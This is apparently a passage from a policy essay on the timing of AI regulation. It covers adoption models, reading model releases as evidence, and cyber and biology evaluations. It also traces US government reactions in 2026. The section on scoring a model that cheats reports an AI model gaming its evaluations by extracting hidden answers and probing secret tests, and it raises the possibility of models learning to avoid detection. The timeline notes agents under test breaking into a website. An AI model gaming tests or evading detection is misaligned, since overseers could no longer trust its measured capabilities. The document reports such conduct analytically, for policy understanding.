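Economists who model AI usually ask how quickly society should adopt it, so for them "waiting" means delaying adoption. They treat slow adoption as the way to keep options open, and a rule that slows adoption would help do that. Ball wants to keep options open by delaying the rule instead.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date and causes damage proportional to the technology's capability, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time. The longer it goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will come, regardless of how many sectors use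 the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Their example has these assumptions:

- The chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- Half of the sectors using the technology when it arrives can't switch back.
- The yearly damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output.

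If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. When a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. Faster improvement also makes a disaster more damaging. This argument holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

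A society may also learn little from a year without a disaster. On these assumptions, one such year lowers the probability that a disaster will ever come from 20% to about 19.2%, and ten lower it to about 13%. If the release of a harmless model provided no more evidence than one such year, it would hardly change anyone's mind.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. A cruder measure, which they call a regulatory sandbox, bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This can still be better than no regulation. They also warn that the results depend on their assumptions. For example, they got the 20% figure by taking a 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to allow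 for lesser disasters. The 40- and 60-year figures illustrate the mechanism and are not recommendations.

#### Learning by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and reached quite different conclusions. In his two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful and society adopts it to 30% of the possible extent, there is a 30% chance of finding out before the second period. Gans calls this "learning by doing", as opposed to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

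Suppose, again for illustration, that full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each period. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The expected harm in one period is 1.2, which exceeds the benefit, so nobody should adopt the technology if they can't learn from doing so. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society loses 0.2 on average in that period, then stops if the technology is harmful. If it is safe, which has a 70% chance, society gains another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the expected value at the start. The expected total gain is 0.43, so the technology is worth trying despite the expected loss at first.

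If society can't undo the adoption, the same experiment is a mistake. There is a 30% chance that society discovers the harm and has to live with it, for a net loss of 3 in the second period. That turns the expected gain of 0.43 into an expected loss of 0.38, and a smaller rollout wouldn't be worthwhile either. If the chance of harm were 26%, though, a rollout of about half the maximum size would be worthwhile.

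Gans sums up how learning affects first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody could learn. In the table, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm even without learning more, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | If society can undo adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | An optimist should slow down; a pessimist may speed up |
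| With time, whether or not anyone uses it | No change | An optimist should slow down; a pessimist shouldn't change |

### Why the models disagree

The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans disagree because they make different assumptions about whether people learn about a technology's harms by using it, and each assumption suits some harms better than others. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A laboratory study might show that students use a chatbot to avoid work, but not how teachers would change their courses in response. By contrast, Gans notes that testing before sale is common for medicines and building materials, where a product behaves in use much as it does in the test.

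Learning by doing is a terrible way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the first evidence may be an attack. If the harm in the previous example were 100 instead of 4, trying the technology would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1.9%, even if society could withdraw it afterwards. But a small group of testers can learn a good deal about such a capability without a general release. Gans describes an intermediate case, beta testing, which produces information with almost no adoption. He attributes it to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), which concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with the risks in the best way for society.

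The models also differ in whether society can undo adoption. It clearly can't with open-weight AI models, and habits can be hard to reverse too. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools use chatbots widely, it may be impossible to go back, even if the chatbots clearly harm learning.

The case for waiting depends on the harm, which is a reason to consider each harm separately instead of "AI regulation" as a whole. A legislature could let people use chatbots at work, watch what happens and correct problems later. It could still require tests for biological capabilities before release, because tests can provide evidence before anyone uses the model and the harm may be irreversible. Gans gave similar policy advice in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people could find harms while the damage was still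 limited. Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as an important subject for future work.

### Newer models of how fast to go

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm and a regulator that learn both as the technology grows and as time passes. Nobody can scale the technology back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. The firm may also gain more than its share of a success or suffer less than its share of a disaster.

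Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator best protects against the worst case with an adjustable speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period that moves as evidence arrives. The firm may do as it likes under the cap, which the regulator sets by working out the path it would choose using only its own information. A firm that likes risk will go slower than the cap allows only if it has learned something bad or expects to, and its caution then helps everyone else too. Of the policies that give this protection, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they had recommended a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota, which the regulator would relax or tighten as it learned more.

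Looking back, Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 pause letter premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is clear only in hindsight, but the learning is a stronger reason, since a long pause would have given up some of that knowledge. They don't say where a speed limit for AI should be or whether any policy is warranted yet.

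#### Using the time to reduce the danger

People can use the time spent waiting to make the technology safer, as well as to watch how it develops. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much that safety work is worth. He imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly chance of humanity losing control of AI below about 1%, and to limit any delay in development to 12 months so that a rival can't catch up.

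In his scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk if nobody did any safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet the risk ceiling within the permitted delay.

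Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity. The scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. One of those judgements is a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. A reader who rejects that figure has no reason to accept the other judgements. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on the figure, because a delay meant for safety research achieves little if the research doesn't work.

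Gan also separates the danger of operating an existing model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first continues. Slowing down can even add to the first, because people use each model for longer before researchers have made it safe. Delaying a rule or a technology therefore isn't automatically the safe choice for a government.

### Where the calculations are weakest

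Nobody can demonstrate that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% rather than 2%, and a calculation based on such a number may look more precise than it is. But people who disagree about the probability can sometimes still agree about timing. In the worked example, with a perfect signal and late action that prevents 90% of the harm, waiting is better than acting now at any probability below 50%. If late action prevents only 40% of the harm, waiting is better only below about 14%. Two people who put the probability at 10% and 40% should therefore both wait in the first case, but they will disagree in the second. It may be more useful to investigate how well late action would work than to refine the probability, since past legislation and the spread of earlier models provide some evidence about late action.

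Putting a number on the harm is harder, because the example measures a catastrophe and the burden of a rule in the same units. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, late action would have to prevent 96% of it, instead of 60%, before waiting made sense. But critics of regulation can argue that the burden is larger too. If a rule also strengthened a few large companies or locked in a bad institution, its burden might be 20 instead of 10, and waiting would be better as long as late action prevented 20% of a harm of 100.

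Acemoglu and Lensman treat damage as lost output and assume that society is indifferent to risk, though they acknowledge that other assumptions could change the answer a great deal. Gan reports the chance of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately. Under one policy that puts safety research first, the chance of catastrophe would be 8% and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, at the lowest research productivity for which both guarantees hold. Keeping the two separate is more transparent, but someone still has to decide whether the added safety justifies the loss to customers.

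The worked example also treats the quality of the signal as fixed, when policy helps to determine it. If developers have to report dangerous test results, a government is more likely to notice a real danger. Suppose that late action prevents 90% of the harm, and that a reporting rule costs 0.5 and raises the chance of detection from 60% to 90%. The total cost of waiting falls from 10.4 to 6.1, so adopting a small rule now makes it sensible to wait on the large one. Policy can also weaken the signal. If a bad result brings expensive restrictions, developers have a reason not to look for one, and a government that stops people from using a model loses whatever it would have learned from that use.

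## What a model release can and cannot show

A model release is evidence about danger, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount by which it should change someone's mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an official puts the chance of a near-term danger at 30%. If the danger is real, the official sees a 0.5 probability that the next major model will disappoint, since dangerous progress can come in small steps. If the danger isn't real, that probability is 0.8. After a disappointing release, the official's belief should be:

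(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.71, or about 21%

After an impressive release, the same formula gives 0.15 / 0.29, or about 52%.

The official learns something either way but won't necessarily act differently. A release changes the right decision only if the probability at which a rule becomes worthwhile lies between 21% and 52%. The rule in the previous section, which costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at any probability above 10%, so it passes after either kind of release. The official's belief would fall to 9.5% only after three disappointing releases in a row, each counting as independent evidence. If the rule cost 60, even an impressive release wouldn't justify it.

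People who start from the same 30% can also disagree about what a release would prove. Everyone in the table gives a disappointing release a probability of 0.8 if the technology is harmless. They differ only in what they expect if it is dangerous.

| How the person expects a real danger to arrive | Chance of a disappointing release if the danger is real | Belief after a disappointing release | Belief after an impressive release |
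|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, with little sign in any one release | 0.75 | 29% | 35% |
| Either gradually or in a leap (the official) | 0.5 | 21% | 52% |
| In a leap that everyone can see | 0.1 | 5% | 66% |

Someone who expects AI to advance in a sudden leap can reasonably conclude from one unimpressive model that most of the danger has passed, while someone who expects gradual progress can reasonably give the same release little weight. More facts about the model won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how AI develops.

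Bayes' rule requires the two possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, to average out to the starting 30%. Anyone who would count a disappointing release as evidence against the danger must therefore count an impressive one as evidence for it. It is inconsistent to treat every dull model as proof of a plateau but dismiss every striking one as marketing, or to count only the striking ones.

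The calculation also assumes that people can tell an impressive release from a disappointing one. If they get it wrong one time in five, the official's belief moves only to 24% or 40%, instead of 21% or 52%. Two releases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such mistakes are common.

### How Washington read GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The Independent's article *OpenAI releases GPT-5* called it a "potential barometer" of whether the hype about AI was justified. At launch, the router, software that sends each question to a suitable version of the model, did not work properly, and users complained about usage limits and the model's new personality.

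Shortly afterwards David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency at the time, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He was specifically rejecting the prediction that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another and that models were specialising. He acknowledged strong progress and added that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, though quite pleased with GPT-5, agreed with the post and reprinted it in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

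The clustering is decent evidence that no company was pulling far ahead of the others. It is little evidence of whether any model could help someone attack a power grid, because five companies can all reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. It may even be a sign of greater risk. Sacks expected open models to provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. If he was right, a dangerous capability would spread soon after it first appeared.

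In *GPT-5*, a post on his AI blog, Zvi quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people in Washington were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was "a failure", and that many of them barely used AI. The Financial Times cited analysts who thought that Washington no longer considered human-level AI a risk and had turned to promoting American chips and models. Zvi replied that the administration had been pursuing that policy for months, so GPT-5 could not have caused it. If so, the release gave officials a new argument for a policy they were already pursuing.

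By one closely watched measure, progress hadn't slowed. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published about a week after the release, pointed out that this fitted the existing exponential trend perfectly, and warned that people like Sacks could gain a false sense of security. In a progress report for that summer, METR (2025) suggested that AI systems' ability to work autonomously might recently have grown faster than the long-term trend.

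METR also judged that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was an on-trend improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is consistent with no improvement over GPT-5, so a single new estimate can't show whether a trend has continued.

GPT-5 looks like a bigger or smaller step depending on which earlier model it is compared with. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* described it as a consolidation of features that OpenAI had introduced since GPT-4. It was not a great leap from o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, and did no better on several coding tests. But unlike the GPT-4 of 2023, it could search the web, run code and reason at length, and it could take in about 256,000 tokens (word fragments) at once instead of about 8,000. Competitors had forced OpenAI to release improvements as they became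 ready. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that releasing models gradually gives institutions time to adjust. But gradual release also makes each step look small, so anyone waiting for a decisive release may not see one.

People who were disappointed because they had expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were right to revise their views. Transformer also reported new METR research, which found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood because of problems with testing, formatting or general quality. A model can therefore be exactly on trend in METR's tests while the tests overstate its usefulness.

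### Version names and training scale

Much of the disappointment came from the name. OpenAI had increased the computing power used for training about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT, so people expected GPT-5 to show what another increase of that size would bring. It couldn't, because OpenAI had probably trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better methods of post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

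According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the old pattern of growth. It used less, so it was weak evidence about what a much larger training run could do. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5, though it said data or other bottlenecks might prevent this.

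OpenAI could easily have given the name GPT-5 to another model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, and Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name to o3. The technology would have been the same, but anyone using the release of GPT-5 to judge AI progress would have reached a different conclusion on a different date.

Version numbers were once more informative. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that researchers found "scaling laws" relating the size of a pretraining run to a model's performance, so regulators who knew what went into a model could roughly predict how large an advance it would be. A version number that stood for a 100-fold increase in computing power therefore gave them a rough forecast. Companies now improve models in several other ways, so a government that waits for "GPT-6" or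 "GPT-7" is letting a company's marketing decision determine when it acts.

### What tests of Mythos found

Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. Within a week, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which let outsiders check the company's claims against independent tests.

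The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Performance was still improving when the institute's computing budget ran out.

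These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the AI Security Institute gave it network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed "Cooling Tower", a simulation that involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

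Journalists drew different conclusions from the same AI Safety Institute report. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated it as a warning. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, judged that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described. Both could cite the institute accurately. A company with old software and no security staff should worry about the successful attacks, while a bank with a large security team should care more about what the institute couldn't test.

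One of the reassuring results, the failure in April, was out of date after about five weeks. In mid-May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, wrote his response in May 2026, after METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon graph at about 16 hours. Some people on social media panicked. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had four main objections:

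- The graph requires only 50% success. At 80% the horizon is much shorter, and nobody has the data for 95% or 99%.
- It covers software tasks, so it can't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours.
- Much of the recent improvement probably came from conventional tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, and not from larger models.
- Mythos was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many tests.

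He also guessed that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid online work.

These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos was close to general intelligence or about to replace most workers. They matter less for hacking. An employer has to check the work of an assistant that fails half the time, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, as in the institute's first test, an attacker making five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But a failed attack may alert the defenders, which the test didn't allow for. Some failures also aren't random. METR found that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying helped only with the rest.

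Marcus's point about tools is similar. It bears on whether companies can keep improving models by making them larger, but an attack does the same harm whether the attacker's skill came from the model or from its harness. On reliability, METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend from a lower starting level. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

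#### Three meanings of "on trend"

Ball and Marcus both placed Mythos near the trend, but Marcus meant the general progress of AI over time, while Ball meant the trend for models of its size and computing power. A model can be near Ball's trend and still come as a shock if its developer has trained an unusually large one.

Mythos was ordinary for its size and in general ability, but well above trend in hacking, the one area that had caused the alarm. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded even the faster rate. It remained unclear whether this was a new trend or a single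 jump.

### Whether reactions followed the trend or the publicity

Many people in Washington took GPT-5 as a sign that the danger had passed, while Mythos prompted an urgent meeting between senior financial officials and the heads of banks. If reactions had followed the general trend, the two models would have had similar receptions. The difference is partly due to how the companies presented them. OpenAI gave a modest model a name that suggested a major advance, and Anthropic introduced Mythos by saying that it was too dangerous to sell.

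But publicity is only part of the explanation, because the level of a capability matters as well as its rate of growth. Steady progress can take a model from failing to finish a network attack to finishing one, and a government is right to react when that happens. GPT-5's launch included no comparable first in hacking. The British results also came from a government body with no product to sell. People who had defended GPT-5 because it was on trend could therefore take Mythos seriously without contradicting themselves, as long as they were worried about what it could do and didn't claim that it proved a general acceleration.

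The White House also knew about the hacking danger already. Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that the plan featured the issue prominently because experts had forecast such abilities for years. The government published the plan in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out. Some officials relaxed that August, although GPT-5 had not refuted the plan's warning.

Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, and these two differed in many other ways. They do show that a release can be misread in either direction, so "wait for the next model" is a risky rule even for someone willing to accept whatever that model shows.

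### Why tests leave room for dispute

Careful testing can correct a mistaken first impression of a model. But testers have to choose how to test, and with the newest models those choices can affect the results more than the differences the testers are trying to measure.

#### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would decide its score. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

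| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure |

Each way of scoring a cheated attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of those take eight hours or longer. The expansion itself changed the estimates for earlier models.

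METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a sensible use of the evidence, but it will not convince someone who suspects a break in the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published text, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

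Better behaviour from the next model might not show that it is safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaves much less, its developer may have made it safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release can't distinguish between these explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

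#### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how few actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares companies' models under the same conditions using its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing the oldest parts. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard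 harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had complained about the test in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its argument was reasonable because people who use its products get those settings.

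The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to a government worried about misuse, because a capable attacker would use the best software available. Many outlets mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had done the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

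Even a perfect score wouldn't have settled whether Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize said when it launched the test that beating it would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra's result does. That is reasonable, because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. But a government waiting for a test score to prove general intelligence could wait forever.

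#### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Randomised trials are more convincing than scores on written questions, because they measure what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to learn a series of tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

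The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, which was not a significant difference. People who think the fears about biology are exaggerated can fairly cite this result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

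Someone who is worried can cite the same paper. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

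The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8% to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. If someone thought such an effect and no effect at all were equally likely, and the test had a 5% false positive rate, a result of "no significant difference" should lower their belief in the effect from 50% to only about 40%.

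Still, the trial is useful evidence against the most dramatic claims, since an improvement of more than 2.6 times on a typical task looks unlikely for those models and users. It can't rule out larger effects from newer models, more practised users or software built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out important obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

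### Where the evidence has converged

People can still come to agree on some questions about a model. The evidence on Mythos's hacking ability, for example, converged quickly. After Anthropic made its claims, a government institute tested the model and found a clear advance over its predecessors. A month later, it recorded better results with a newer version. The independent software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the first round of tests supported Anthropic's claims. The companies that joined Project Glasswing evidently took the danger seriously too.

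Some people also changed their minds, or at least conceded something. Ball decided that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work. Marcus rejected the panic but called Mythos "awfully good at coding" compared with earlier models. ARC Prize had predicted that even when AI systems solved its games, they would need many more actions than people. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, and ARC Prize acknowledged that the gap it had expected was gone. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model a "meaningful step change".

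Companies also changed their behavior. Developers normally announce a model to sell it, but Anthropic announced Mythos and held it back. Forgoing revenue is better evidence of sincere concern than a warning would be, though the decision also brought the company much attention.

Agreement is strongest on narrow questions, such as whether a model can finish a particular attack on an undefended network. It is much weaker on whether the model could defeat a good security team, and weaker still on whether AI is approaching general intelligence. A government that wants to use a release to settle a question should therefore choose a narrow one and write down beforehand which test, harness and scoring method will count.

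People can agree about AI capabilities but disagree about policy, or the reverse. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus expected progress in large language models to slow. He still wanted governments to start preparing immediately, even if there was only a 5% chance that he was wrong, partly because a global treaty can take a decade. His threshold for acting is far below the 21% in the example at the start of this section, so a disappointing release would give him no reason to stop. Ball accepted that Mythos was dangerous but objected that a licensing agency concentrates power, and a stronger model would not resolve that objection.

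Evidence about AI capabilities can also appear without a public release, or well after one. The strongest evidence about AI hacking in early 2026 came from a model that the public couldn't use, so a government watching only for general releases would have missed it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't measure every important one. In May 2026 its tracker still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Biology studies take longer, because cells grow slowly and novices need weeks to learn. When Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the newest model in it was six months old.

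## How the United States reacted to new models in 2026

In 2024 Ball predicted that the American government would react aggressively once a model proved dangerous. The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos is the best test of that prediction so far. The White House and the Commerce Department acted within weeks, and at one point forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by early December, eight months after Mythos was announced.

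| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | 0 |
| 29 April | An official confirms that the White House opposes wider access to Mythos | 22 |
| 21 May | President Trump cancels the signing of an executive order on frontier models | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | 56 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
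| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 80 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic | 84 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that GPT-5.6 has a green light for broad release | 92 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | 95–97 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary review framework | 116 |
| 3 August | The White House says the framework is complete but doesn't publish it | 118 |
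| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | 155 |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | 175 |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | 210 |
| 4 December | AP reports no consensus on what a federal law should contain | 241 |

The first known intervention came after 22 days, and the first with legal force after 66. Both are well under the 6 to 18 months that Ball had considered, so he was right that officials would not be indifferent. But the count starts late, because Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it, as Dave Kasten pointed out in a comment quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Acting against one company is also much quicker than writing a rule for all of them.

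### The intervention over Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 companies and organisations, and later in April it proposed adding roughly 70 more. Officials told the company that they opposed the expansion because of security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work with the model.

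The security concern had some basis. A small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). The concern about computing power gives less reason to call the intervention a safety measure, because it was partly about the government's own priority for access.

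Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no concrete threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models and had reason to avoid a second dispute. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, agreed that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets such capabilities. He quoted Ball's description of the result as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" and blamed the improvisation on legislators, who had ignored years of proposals for dealing with models relevant to national security.

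Hashim is right that a law could have named someone to make the decision and given Anthropic a way to appeal, but it might not have told that person what to decide. A law written in 2024 would probably not have anticipated a dispute over whether 50 or 120 organisations should have early access to a model that finds security holes. Officials would still have needed to use their judgement, though within a known procedure.

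Ball was more worried about what the government would do with its control. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, he criticised administration officials for playing down catastrophic risks but thought that overreaction could do much more damage. Software companies almost always want to fix the vulnerabilities they find, whereas governments sometimes keep them secret to use for spying or attacks. An overreaction would therefore give more power over Mythos to the one legitimate actor with a reason to leave software insecure. Ball wanted American software companies to have the model, even if they then fixed vulnerabilities that US intelligence agencies were using.

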